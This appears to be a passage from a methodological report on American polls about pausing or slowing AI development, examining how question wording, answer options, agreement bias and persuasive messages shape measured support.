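Verasight didn't tell respondents whether companies would stop voluntarily or the government would force them to. Data for Progress asked about a federal bill that would require a pause, and found about the same support but more opposition (25% compared with 16%). Only about 7% of its respondents took no side. Some people who are unsure about a pause in the abstract may oppose it as legislation, but the bill's added ban on superintelligence could explain the higher opposition equally well.

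Naming the government might have a larger effect on the gap between the parties. In the Rethink Priorities poll of April 2023, Democrats and Republicans did not clearly differ on a six-month pause, but Democrats were more favorable toward a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. One possible reason is that some respondents imagined companies pausing on their own. When Data for Progress asked about the bill, 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported it. If each party made up about a third of the sample, the margin of error on that 9-point gap is around 6 points, so the gap is probably real, though small for a proposal from two progressive lawmakers.

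Support for measures that could slow AI may depend partly on who oversees AI. Demand Progress found that 57% favored more government oversight of AI companies even if it slowed AI down, while 86% in the Quinnipiac poll accepted independent safety standards when the question also mentioned slower progress. "Government oversight" may put off some people who would welcome "independent" standards. But the polls were also about a year apart, one sampled voters and the other adults, and greater oversight is a vaguer demand than a safety standard.

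The Future of Life Institute's survey also suggests that people want scientists involved. When asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, respondents most often chose international scientific organizations, followed closely by national government agencies. Technology companies came fourth overall but first among people who scored low on the AI quiz. This question was about who should make decisions in general, so it doesn't show that a pause would gain support if scientists decided when to end it.

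A ban can be popular even if it includes international enforcement. CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland, asked Americans whether the United States should work toward a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Respondents first considered arguments on both sides. Majorities of 60–64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including the argument that it could give enemies an advantage, but 74% still favored it. Weapons that kill without human control are easier to oppose than AI in general, which people also associate with medical advances and useful software, so this result is weak evidence of support for a worldwide pause on all advanced systems.

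### Testing one part at a time

All of these comparisons are between separate polls, or between separate questions that the same people answered. YouGov's 2023 experiment varied only the arguments, so it does not estimate the effect of scope, length, condition or actor.

A pollster could estimate how four parts of the question affect support with a factorial experiment, which varies each part independently. Half the respondents would read about pausing "some kinds of AI development" and half about pausing systems that outperform humans at most tasks. The pause would last at least six months or at least five years, with or without the added condition that developers prove the systems safe. Either companies or the federal government would impose it. These choices make 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 wordings, and each respondent would get one at random.

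This design needs fewer respondents because each one counts in all four comparisons. To measure the effect of the safety condition, the pollster compares everyone who read it with everyone who did not, regardless of which versions of the other parts they saw. With 3,000 respondents, fewer than 200 people would see each wording, but each comparison would have about 1,500 people on either side. Before weighting, that gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect.

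A pollster would need a larger sample to learn whether the parts affect one another, for example whether "until proven safe" raises support for a five-year pause more than for a six-month one. This means comparing two differences in support, each based on half the sample. To have the same 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap between those differences, the pollster would need about four times as many people, or 12,000, which is still fewer than the 20,810 who answered YouGov's first pause question.

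## Does saying that AI moves too fast mean wanting a pause?

The share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast is about the same as the share who support a pause when pollsters offer only support or opposition. In four polls from 2026, 63–71% called the pace too fast, while 64–68% supported the conditional pauses described above. The two questions may not measure the same wish, though, because similar totals can come from different people. If 64% of the public say "too fast" and 67% favor a pause, as few as 31% might hold both views (64 + 67 − 100). The real overlap is surely larger, but it can't be calculated from these totals alone.

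Saying that AI moves too fast is a judgment about its speed, and it leaves open whether the remedy should be a slowdown, a halt or something else. A passenger who thinks the driver is going too fast usually wants the driver to slow down rather than stop.

Headlines often blur the difference between thinking AI moves too fast and wanting a pause. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach that manages risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Neither answer called for a halt. Careful development might be slow, but a company could also take more care by hiring more testers. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. That question doesn't measure disapproval, because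 people can welcome progress that is faster than they expected.

### The speed questions of 2026

Pew Research Center (2026) asked members of its American Trends Panel, a probability sample, whether "artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing" too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, with "not sure" as a fourth answer. Pew varied whether "too quickly" or "too slowly" came first, so that the order wouldn't consistently favor either answer.

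YouGov asked about the speed of AI twice in May, in its polls for The Economist. The first question was "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" and the published results, summarized in YouGov (2026), include no "not sure" answer. About three weeks later, YouGov asked "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" and listed "don't know" as an answer (The Economist/YouGov, 2026).

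In late September, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) interviewed a probability sample online and by phone about the speed of AI development in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that a quarter were content with the pace. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story about the poll, gives the exact figure as 27%.

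| Poll | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure | "Too fast" among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 17–23 | 5,119 adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| Economist/YouGov, May 9–11 | 1,549 adult citizens | 71% | 27% | 2% | None | 71% |
| Economist/YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 1,604 adult citizens | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% | None reported | 65% |

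### Does "not sure" explain the differences?

The two YouGov polls, taken from the same panel in the same month, are the best evidence on this point. The share of respondents who said "too fast" was 71% in the poll without a "don't know" option and 65% in the poll with one. The 6-point difference is larger than its margin of error, which is a little under 4 points with typical weights. It is also about the size one would expect. The 12% who chose "don't know" would account for the first poll's result if, without that option, 6 points of them had gone to "too fast", 5 to "about right" and 1 to "too slow".

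On that reading, only half of the undecided would have called the pace too fast, compared with 74% of people who had a view. That is plausible, since people who haven't thought much about AI have less reason to complain about its speed. But YouGov did not randomly assign people to the two versions of the question, which it called only "similar". The wording also changed, and the second version came right after a question about whether AI can think and reason better than humans.

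Other answers in these polls fit the same explanation. In early May, respondents could not answer "not sure" about the pace of AI, but 24% gave that answer about AI's long-term effect on society. "About right" got 27% in both polls without a reported "not sure" answer and 19% and 22% in the polls with one, so some undecided people probably choose "about right" when they can't say "not sure". All four polls offered "about right", so its presence can't explain why their results differ. Without that option, about a fifth to a quarter of respondents would have to choose another answer.

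Pew found 63% and the second YouGov poll found 65%, a difference within the margin of error, even though Pew uses a probability sample and YouGov an opt-in panel. This is mildly reassuring about opt-in panels, at least for this question, although a real change in opinion between February and May could have hidden a difference between the samples.

AP-NORC's result is harder to explain. Among people with a view, 65% called the pace too fast, compared with 71–75% in the other three polls. Another 8% called it too slow, at least four times the share in any other poll. AP-NORC didn't offer a "not sure" answer, but that can't be the whole reason, because YouGov's first poll didn't offer one either and only 2% chose "too slow".

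Most of the difference comes from Republicans. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought development was too fast, while YouGov's first poll found 77% and 68%. By October, President Trump had pushed back against slowing AI down, according to Fortune, and some Republicans may have followed him. The question's focus on the United States may also have led respondents to compare American technology with other countries'. Or the pollsters may have differed in how they classified people who only lean toward a party.

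The two polls even found opposite age patterns. In YouGov's poll, 79% of people aged 65 and over said "too fast", compared with 64% of those under 30. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 or older. Opinion could have shifted over the summer, but a reversal this large may also mean that YouGov's opt-in panel and AP-NORC's probability panel reach different kinds of young people.

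### Could registered voters be less worried?

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, reported that half of 1,502 registered voters surveyed in September thought AI was moving too fast, the lowest share of the year. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. The poll's sponsor was a new organization launched by Alex Bores, an unsuccessful congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed, so the low figure is unlikely to come from a wish to make voters look relaxed about AI.

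Polling registered voters instead of all adults can't explain much of the gap either. Registered voters make up roughly three quarters of adult citizens and a slightly smaller share of all adults. If half of them say "too fast", nearly every unregistered adult would also have to say it for the total to reach AP-NORC's 64%, and voters and nonvoters don't ordinarily differ that much.

Given the opinions in the table, a "not sure" option could have lowered the figure to 50% only if between about a quarter and a third of voters had chosen it, far more than the 16% in Pew's poll. Different wording, a longer list of answers or earlier questions in the survey could also have lowered the figure. The result is a reason not to treat "about two thirds" as a fixed fact about the public, but it is weak evidence that voters are calmer about AI than other adults.

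### Wanting to slow AI down without stopping it

The CBS News poll published on September 18 found that Americans preferred slowing AI development to stopping it. Most Americans also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Respondents expressed optimism about scientific advances and concern about jobs, and pessimism outweighed optimism overall.

Fear of AI acting on its own is one of the main arguments for a halt. If most people have that fear and the public still prefers slowing down to stopping, then worry about AI, even about serious harm, is a poor indicator of support for a halt.

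In the Quinnipiac poll released later that month, 30% of adults chose a stop, while 64% in AP-NORC's poll thought AI was developing too fast. If both samples represent the same public, a rough estimate is that at least 34% of adults (64 − 30) think AI is moving too fast but would not choose a stop. That is more than half of the people who say "too fast".

Some people also want AI companies to slow down or stop without thinking that AI is moving too fast. In the Quinnipiac poll, 77% wanted companies to stop or slow down, including 47% who chose a slowdown. That total is 13 points higher than the share who told AP-NORC that the pace was too fast. Someone can find the present speed acceptable and still want companies to take the next steps more slowly. People with no firm view of the speed may also choose a slowdown because it sounds like a sensible middle option. The exact sizes of these groups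 are uncertain because the comparison combines two polls that asked different questions.

### Why a person can say "too fast" and oppose a pause

People can say that AI moves too fast without supporting a pause. The simplest reason is that they want development to slow down without stopping. They may also have other remedies in mind or doubt that a pause would work.

"Too fast" usually means too fast for something, such as the law, schools or the job market. Fortune reported that leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast for the law could instead ask Congress to work faster. If Congress caught up, that would resolve the complaint without slowing AI.

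Others may not trust anyone to run a pause. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% of adults have little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten aren't confident that American companies will develop and use it responsibly. Many people must distrust both, since the two groups add up to well over 100%. Their distrust of companies is a reason to want outside control, but they also have reason to doubt that a federal pause would be fair or effective.

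A person may also think a pause is futile or harmful. The Future of Life Institute (2025) noted that respondents in its survey saw the development of advanced AI as inevitable to some degree, even though they wanted strong safeguards. People who expect other countries to carry on may prefer safeguards to a halt that only the United States would observe. (Slightly fewer than half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll considered competing with China highly important.)

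Many people who think AI is moving too fast don't expect it to be bad for society. In Pew's survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, but only 40% expected its effect on society over the next 20 years to be negative. So at least 23% of adults, more than a third of those who said "too quickly", gave that answer without predicting a negative effect. They may have expected a mix of good and bad, or felt unsure.

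Similarly, in the late May YouGov poll, 65% said that AI was advancing too quickly, but only 22% agreed with a claim adapted from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence. At least 43% therefore thought the pace too quick without agreeing with that claim (65 − 22). Another 65%, overlapping with the first, agreed that AI would open up new ways of doing things that people cannot yet imagine. At least 30% must have held both views (65 + 65 − 100). These people have a reason to want development to continue, though perhaps at a pace that leaves time to adapt.

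### What a yes to a pause can hide

A question that only lets people support or oppose a pause makes those who want a slowdown choose between two policies they don't want. If the present speed of development is 100 and a halt is 0, someone who prefers 50 has to choose between 0 and 100.

| Preferred speed | Number of people | Opinion of the present speed | Closer to their preference |
|---|---|---|---|
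| 100 | 35 | About right | No pause |
| 70 | 25 | Too fast | No pause |
| 30 | 25 | Too fast | Pause |
| 0 | 15 | Too fast | Pause |

In this example, 65 people say "too fast". If everyone answers the pause question by picking whichever is closer to their own preference, a halt or the current speed, 40 people support a pause and 60 oppose it. Only 15 of the 40 supporters want development to stop. The other 25 would rather have a large slowdown but prefer a halt to no change.

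People may not answer so literally. Those who prefer a speed of 70 might say they support a pause because it is their only chance to object to the present speed. Support would then be 65%, the same as the share who say "too fast", although only 15 people want a halt. This may partly explain why the two figures are so close in real polls. A pollster who sees only the total can't tell which supporters want a halt, which prefer one to no change, and which are only objecting to the present speed.

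Opposition to a pause is just as ambiguous. Of the 60 opponents in the literal version, 25 think AI is moving too fast, so a critic of a pause could not fairly claim that all 60 are satisfied with the current pace.

Asking about several policies separately helps only if the pollster also publishes how the answers overlap. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported a pause. The share who supported slow development but not a pause could be anywhere from 9% (if all pause supporters also supported slow development) to 36% (if the overlap was as small as possible). A cross-tabulation of the two answers would give the actual figure.

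The length of the pause also matters, because a short pause can delay AI less than a long slowdown. If developers stop for six months and then work at full speed for eighteen, they make as much progress in two years as they would at three-quarters speed throughout. Working at half speed for two years would delay them by a full year. Someone who wants a large slowdown might therefore reject a six-month pause as too weak, while someone who wants a small one might accept it as a way to achieve that. A pollster could check for this by asking both supporters and opponents of the pause how fast they would want AI development to go once it ended.

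## How do the answers on offer change the result?

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll tested a temporary ban on more powerful AI against two alternatives. It asked 1,007 likely voters three main questions, each offering a choice between two approaches to AI regulation. Under "no regulation", users would be responsible for any illegal activity and AI developers would face no new rules. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to meet safety and security standards for their most advanced models. Under the ban, building systems more powerful than existing ones would be illegal "for the time being", until research had proved them safe.

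| Choice | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | Standards 78%, no regulation 8% | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% | 19% |
| Ban or standards | Ban 21%, standards 66% | 13% |

Support for the ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was standards rather than no regulation. This gap is nearly as large as the 48 points between this 21% and YouGov's 69% in April 2023, but it appeared with the same pollster, dates and respondents. The two descriptions of the ban differed only in a few words at the end, which are very unlikely to have mattered.

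### How the same voters can choose a ban and then reject it

Nobody has to change their mind to produce these results. Suppose 100 voters rank the three policies as follows.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Ban | Standards | No regulation |
| 55 | Standards | Ban | No regulation |
| 12 | Standards | No regulation | Ban |
| 9 | No regulation | Standards | Ban |

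When the pollster offers a ban or no regulation, 79 voters (24 + 55) pick the ban, but only 24 pick it when the alternative is standards. The difference comes from the 55 voters in the second row, who prefer a ban to no regulation but like standards better than a ban. These invented numbers match the real poll after leaving out people who weren't sure. In that poll, the ban got 79% against no regulation (63 out of 80) and 24% against standards (21 out of 87).

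Other rankings could produce the same totals, but the real results set some limits. At least 29% of respondents must have preferred standards to the ban and the ban to no regulation (66 + 63 − 100). At least 44% must have preferred standards to both alternatives (78 + 66 − 100), and at most 21% could have preferred the ban to both.

The AI Policy Institute concluded that support for the ban looked more like "a refusal of the unregulated alternative" than a call for prohibition. That describes the 55 voters in the example well, but their support would still count if a ban were the only policy Congress could agree on. Whether 63% or 21% is the more useful figure depends on which alternatives are realistic.

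When a poll question offers only support or oppose, respondents have to assume what would happen without a pause. In the example, 79 voters would support a ban if they assumed AI would otherwise go unregulated, and 24 would if they expected safety standards. In earlier polls, 64–68% supported conditional pauses on support-or-oppose questions, close to the 63% who chose the ban over no regulation. Many respondents may therefore have been comparing a pause with weak regulation or none. That would be a natural assumption, since 74% of Americans said in a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

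The alternative offered also affects which groups seem to favor a ban most. According to breakdowns from the AI Policy Institute (2026), 68% of women and 58% of men chose the ban over no regulation, but 21% of each group chose it over standards. People with and without a college degree were equally likely to prefer the ban to no regulation (63%), but when the alternative was standards, 25% of those without a degree chose the ban, compared with 13% of graduates.

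### Did the descriptions favor standards?

Standards had the most attractive description of the three options. It was the only one that named dangers the policy would prevent, such as people using AI to make bioweapons and AI "evading human control". The ban's description said that building more powerful systems would be "illegal". The description of the no-regulation option didn't mention any benefits, such as faster medical research or lower costs. The description of standards didn't mention any drawbacks, although other questions in the poll mentioned red tape and slower innovation. The wording probably increased support for standards over both alternatives, and may have increased support for the ban over no regulation.

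All 1,007 people answered all three questions, so differences between groups of respondents can't explain the swing. But answering all three may have affected how people saw each one. The published questionnaire puts standards against no regulation first, then a ban against no regulation, then a ban against standards. If respondents saw the questions in that order, they had just read about standards when they had to choose between a ban and no regulation. Some may have answered "not sure" because the policy they wanted was missing, which would fit the higher share of unsure answers on that question.

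Respondents had also answered several questions about government safety reviews and said whether they agreed that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of powerful AI systems. Those questions could have made any cautious policy more appealing, but an earlier poll suggests that they had little effect. In January 2026 the institute offered the same three choices to 2,830 likely voters in ten closely contested House districts, without the statement about losing control or most of the questions about safety reviews. The ban beat no regulation 62% to 20% and lost to standards 22% to 64% (AI Policy Institute, *Generic Toplines*, 2026). Because the January poll listed the choices in the same order and described them in nearly the same words, it can't show whether the order or the descriptions mattered.

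The institute openly favors a cautious approach to AI. AI Policy Institute's *New Poll*, a press release about an earlier survey, describes a need to "gauge and shape public opinion" and to press lawmakers to act. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) says the organization educates people about the "urgent need for public oversight" of AI. These aims are a good reason to check whether the institute made the no-regulation option sound worse than supporters of that option would. They help less in judging the choice between a ban and standards, because both are cautious policies.

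The earlier press release also shows why it helps to check what a "forced" choice involved. It says the survey made voters choose among four approaches, from pausing AI to letting companies develop it freely. But it reports that 80% preferred mandatory safety measures and 24% preferred self-regulation by companies. These figures add up to 104%, so some voters must have picked more than one approach. The release gives no figure for the pause.

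The general pattern doesn't depend on the institute's wording. When Quinnipiac offered four options in September 2026, including a slowdown, only 30% wanted companies to stop. The exact size of the drop is less certain, because a description of the ban that mentioned bioweapons and loss of control might have won back some of the voters who chose standards.

### A ban on local data centers

The June poll included similar choices about data centers, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. When the alternative to keeping new data centers out of their community was allowing them with no AI-specific regulation, 57% of voters preferred to keep them out and 21% would allow them. When the alternative was allowing them with AI guardrails, 38% preferred to keep them out and 47% would allow them.

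The 19-point drop is less than half the drop for the AI ban, perhaps because the guardrails did little about people's main objections. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of those who opposed a local data center gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. The institute's guardrails were mostly rules on safety, security and transparency, along with help for workers whose jobs were at risk, and covered none of these objections. Opposition still fell, which suggests that some voters care about AI itself as well as the data center, or that the long list of protections appealed to them.

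When voters could choose a regulated data center, an unregulated one or none, 47% chose the regulated one and 38% chose none. When the only choices were a regulated or an unregulated data center, the regulated one won 73% to 6%. People who wanted neither could only pick the one they disliked less or say they weren't sure. At least 11% of respondents (73 + 38 − 100) chose the regulated data center in that question even though they preferred none when they had the choice. A press release, AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), uses the 73% result to claim that the same facility gets "majority support" once it has guardrails.

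Questions that ask only whether people support or oppose a data center give results closer to the 57% than to the 38%. Quinnipiac found that 65% opposed an AI data center in their community, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June and July 61% opposed new data centers in their area. As with the pause, people seem to assume there will be no special safeguards unless the pollster mentions them.

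### What happens to people in the middle

The data center polls also show how offering a neutral answer can change the result. In March 2026, Quinnipiac reported 65% opposition and 24% support in a poll with no neutral answer. Annenberg interviewed people from February 17 to March 20 and let them say they neither supported nor opposed new data centers. It found 49% opposed, 21% in support and 30% neutral. Opposition was 16 points lower than in Quinnipiac's poll, while support was only 3 points lower.

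If the neutral answer caused the difference, most people who chose it were leaning against data centers. But Quinnipiac also interviewed people by phone and asked about an "AI data center", while Annenberg used an online panel and left out "AI". The date matters too. Opposition in Annenberg's poll rose from 49% to 61% by the summer, although the question was the same and most of the respondents had taken part both times. Comparing Annenberg's summer poll with Quinnipiac's March poll would have shown a difference of only 4 points, which might have suggested that the neutral answer hardly mattered.

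Roser's November 2026 comparison covers five probability-sample surveys of Americans' general views on AI. Four asked people to weigh the good against the bad, or excitement against concern, and their results can be compared directly.

| Survey, 2026 | Positive | In the middle | Negative | No answer or not sure | Negative minus positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 9% | 37% | 52% | 1% | 43 |
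| Gallup, May | 9% | 52% | 39% | None reported | 30 |
| Annenberg, June–July | 18% | 35% | 39% | 8% | 21 |
| Quinnipiac, March | 34% | Not offered | 55% | 11% | 21 |

Roser found more negative than positive views in every survey, including the fifth, in which 17% told the polling company Ipsos that AI was "extremely bad" for society and 2% said "extremely good". But the share with a positive view was almost four times as high in Quinnipiac's poll as in Pew's. Pew Research Center (2026) asked how the growing use of AI in daily life made people feel, while Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or harm in their daily lives. Even so, the lack of a middle answer in Quinnipiac's question probably explains much of the gap. NBC News also got a result close to Quinnipiac's when it asked registered voters to weigh the benefits of AI against its costs, with 34% saying the benefits were greater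 and 57% the costs (The Washington Times, 2026).

Better evidence comes from a Monmouth University phone poll of 805 adults (2023), which put questions with and without a middle answer to the same people. When Monmouth asked about AI's effect on society, 9% expected more good than harm, 41% more harm than good, and 46% about equal amounts. Soon afterward, Monmouth asked whether machines that think for themselves would help or hurt people's quality of life, without offering a middle answer, and 34% were positive and 56% negative. The subjects of the two questions differ, but they are similar enough to suggest that many people who chose the middle answer leaned one way or the other.

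People who gave neutral answers didn't all lean the same way. From Monmouth's first question to its second, the positive share rose by 25 points and the negative share by 15. In the data center polls, opposition gained far more than support when there was no neutral answer. So a pollster can't assume that neutral people would divide like everyone else. These polls also don't show how the 20% who gave a neutral answer on the six-month pause in 2023 would have divided if made to choose.

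Middle answers can also differ in meaning. Pew's "equally concerned and excited" suits people with strong but mixed feelings, while "neither support nor oppose" suits people with no strong feelings. Mixed feelings about AI are common. When Quinnipiac asked about excitement and concern separately, 35% were at least somewhat excited and 80% were at least somewhat concerned, so at least 15% were both (35 + 80 − 100). Someone with mixed feelings about AI might still firmly support a pause in order to keep the benefits and reduce the risks.

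A question with only three answers can miss a change in how strongly people feel. The share of Pew's respondents who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in summer 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Someone who was slightly more concerned in 2023 and is very worried now would give the same answer both times. On Quinnipiac's question, which has no middle answer, the share expecting more harm than good rose from 44% to 55% between April 2025 and March 2026. Gallup (2026) found a rise from 31% to 39% over roughly the same period, but this only returned the figure to about its 2023 level (40%). These trends leave some doubt about whether Americans are more worried now than in mid-2023, but they give no sign of growing enthusiasm.

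### Why Monmouth and Rethink Priorities disagreed

The number of answer choices may also help explain why 48% of respondents in Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll expected AI to do more good than harm, while only 9% did in Monmouth's. Rethink Priorities offered more degrees of good and harm, and only 19% of its respondents chose the middle position, compared with 46% in Monmouth's poll. Some people who leaned slightly one way may have answered "equal" in Monmouth's poll because the other choices seemed too strong.

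The extra degrees of good and harm can't be the only reason the answers were more positive in the Rethink Priorities poll. The middle group was 27 points smaller in that poll, but if all 27 points had gone to "more good", that share would have risen from 9% to only 36%, not to 48%. The share expecting more harm was also 10 points lower, and extra degrees give people no reason to switch from one side to the other.

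The two remaining explanations are Monmouth's description of AI as computers that think for themselves and Rethink Priorities' use of a sample from Prolific. Gallup's results suggest the sample is the more likely explanation, because they probably wouldn't match Monmouth's so closely if Monmouth's description had frightened many people. In 2023, 40% of Gallup's respondents expected more harm than good, compared with 41% of Monmouth's, and in 2026 Gallup's positive and negative shares were both within 2 points of Monmouth's. Monmouth had also found nearly the same pattern in 2015, when 11% expected more good, 42% more harm and 43% equal amounts.

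### When people can say they aren't sure

Offering "not sure" doesn't necessarily lower the share of people who choose the most popular answer. In June 2026, Pew asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs over the next 20 years and offered "not sure". Quinnipiac asked about AI's effect on job opportunities in March, and only about 5% of its respondents gave no answer.

| Effect on jobs | Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Pew, June 2026 |
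|---|---|---|
| Fewer | 70% | 71% |
| More | 7% | 5% |
| Not much difference | 18% | 10% |
| Not sure or no answer | 5% | 15% |

Practically the same share expected fewer jobs, but the share expecting little difference was 8 points lower in Pew's poll. People without a view on jobs may say that AI won't make much difference when they can't easily say they are unsure. A support-or-oppose question about a pause has no similar middle answer, so unless the pollster adds "not sure" or a neutral option, people without a view have to pick a side or refuse to answer. The choice of options could therefore affect support for a pause more than it affected the answers about jobs.

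### Agreement bias

Some polls ask people to agree or disagree with a statement. These polls risk agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Some people agree out of politeness, and others because it takes less effort than thinking of an objection. Like other mental shortcuts in surveys, agreement bias should be more common on subjects people have not thought about.

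Suppose 45 out of 100 people want regulation that slows AI down, 35 don't want it, and 20 agree with any statement. If a pollster asks whether they agree with "I support regulation that slows AI", 65 say yes. If the statement is "I oppose regulation that slows AI", 55 say yes, so either side could claim a majority. A pollster can detect the problem by giving each version to a random half of the sample. The two results, 65% and 55%, add up to 120%, and the extra 20 points come from people who would agree with both statements.

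The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by the research organization Sentience Institute, has asked about some of the strictest policies. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023, 63% of American adults supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can have positive and negative experiences. The paper also reports widespread support for slowing AI development.

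AIMS words policy proposals as statements, so agreement bias could have raised these figures. People who agree with every statement can have made up no more than 38% of respondents in 2023, because only 38% agreed that year with "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs" (37% did in 2021). Their real share is surely much lower, since many people must have sincerely supported legal rights. A weaker tendency, such as agreeing only when a statement sounds reasonable, could still affect more people.

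Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used the 2023 survey to study who supports slowing AI and who supports bans. People who trusted the government more were more likely to favor regulation, while people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to. A habit of giving positive answers would have made people who say they trust AI companies more likely to say they support regulation, so at least some of the support reflects real opinions about AI.

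The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll contained three agree-or-disagree statements in a row. Respondents agreed by 82% to 8%, with 10% unsure, that companies should hold off on smarter-than-human AI until they can show they can control it. In addition, 84% agreed that Congress should address the risk of losing control, and 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. None of the statements mentioned a drawback. Agreeing was the cautious answer to all three, so the results can't separate caution from a habit of agreeing.

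Agreement bias alone is unlikely to have produced the 82% majority. If 15% of respondents agree with anything, sincere agreement would still be 67%. About a third of the sample would have to agree automatically to bring it below half. Agreement bias also doesn't explain well why this result is 19 points higher than the 63% support for a ban on smarter-than-human AI in AIMS, because it should raise both figures. People who agreed with the institute's statement were agreeing only that companies should wait until they could show control, which is easier to accept than a ban with no stated end. The gap may also reflect the three years between the surveys.

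Asking people whether they agree with a statement also leaves out the alternatives, much as a support-or-oppose question does. The group of voters in which 82% agreed that companies should wait also preferred standards to a temporary ban by 66% to 21%. At least 48% of the group must therefore have both agreed with the statement and chosen standards over the ban (82 + 66 − 100). These answers can be consistent, because the statement covered only AI smarter than humans, while the ban covered anything more powerful than existing systems. The standards also required companies to prevent AI from escaping human control, so many voters may have thought that standards would achieve the statement's aim without a general halt.

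## How far do messages for and against move opinion before the question is asked?

A pollster can put an argument in the question itself, as YouGov did when it cited the pause letter's supporters and critics, or show respondents an article, speech or video first. Anthis and colleagues took the first approach in 2023 by writing a second version of YouGov's pause question from the critics' point of view.

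An article or video can take several minutes, compared with a few seconds for a clause in the question, and has room for evidence, examples and a named expert, so it should change more minds. But once all the respondents have read about the dangers of AI, the share who support a pause no longer describes the public, most of whom haven't read the same article. The useful figure is the difference in support between people who saw the message and similar people who did not.

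To measure how far messages move opinion on a pause, a researcher would randomly assign people to see a pro-pause message, an anti-pause message, both or neither, and then ask everyone the same question about a pause. A study from April 2023 asked about a pause, but its write-up describes no control group of people who answered without seeing a message. Four other experiments had control groups but asked about AI development or regulation instead.

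### Asking about a pause before and after a news item

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to inform the public about threats to human survival, recruited 300 US residents through Prolific in April 2023. It asked them whether AI labs should pause training of systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months, and whether the government should impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly. They then read or watched one news item about AI and answered again.

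| Answer | Labs should pause: before | After | Government should impose a pause: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24% | 39% | 22% | 35% |
| Maybe | 37% | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| No | 39% | 27% | 44% | 31% |

Support for a pause by the labs rose by 15 points, and net support went from −15 to +12. The "maybe" group hardly changed in size, probably because people who moved from "no" to "maybe" replaced others who moved from "maybe" to "yes". Support for a government moratorium rose almost as much. Among people who wanted the labs to pause, the share who also wanted the government to step in grew from 70% to 80%.

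The study covered seven items from five news outlets, with 50 people per item. That would make 350 people, so either the total or the list must be slightly off. Support afterward was highest, at 54%, among people who saw CNN's item with the computer scientist Stuart Russell or CNBC's with the psychologist Gary Marcus. Both items had headlines that called for a pause. Support fell in one group that saw a Fox News item. An explicit call for a pause may persuade people more than general news about danger, but groups of 50 are too small to show this. In a group that size, the margin of error on 54% is about 14 points, and the margin on the difference between two groups is about 20. The two groups at 54% may also have started with above-average support, so that figure doesn't show how far their opinions moved.

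The overall rise of 15 points is too large to be chance, but the news items may not have caused all of it. Anyone who sees the same question before and after an article can guess what the researchers are looking for. Some people will give the answer they think is wanted, while others will stick to their first answer, which would hide part of the real effect. A control group could have answered the question twice with an unrelated article in between. If support in that group had risen by 5 points, the news items would account for only 10 of the 15.

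The starting level is also surprisingly low. In the same month and on the same website, Rethink Priorities found 51% support for a six-month pause, though it worded the question differently, offered different answers and adjusted its sample to match the country. Some people who "somewhat support" a pause may answer "maybe" when the only other choices are yes and no. If so, part of the 15-point rise came from people who already leaned toward a pause and became firmer. A reader of the study pointed out that Prolific users were unusually liberal and educated, and the nonprofit's summary mentions no weighting to correct for that.

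Participants also rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they would be to vote in a referendum on a temporary halt. The average rose by 1.5 after CNN's item and after a *Time* essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for shutting AI development down. It rose by 0.1 after a Fox News article. The rating measures interest in voting rather than support for a halt, because a person who has just decided to vote against one would also give a higher number.

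### Other studies without a control group

Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterward, 80% said they had become more supportive of federal AI regulation, including 32% who said "much more supportive". These figures are much less informative than a before-and-after comparison, because they rely on people's own reports of how their views changed. Someone who already favored regulation and liked the material could easily say "more supportive" without having changed position.

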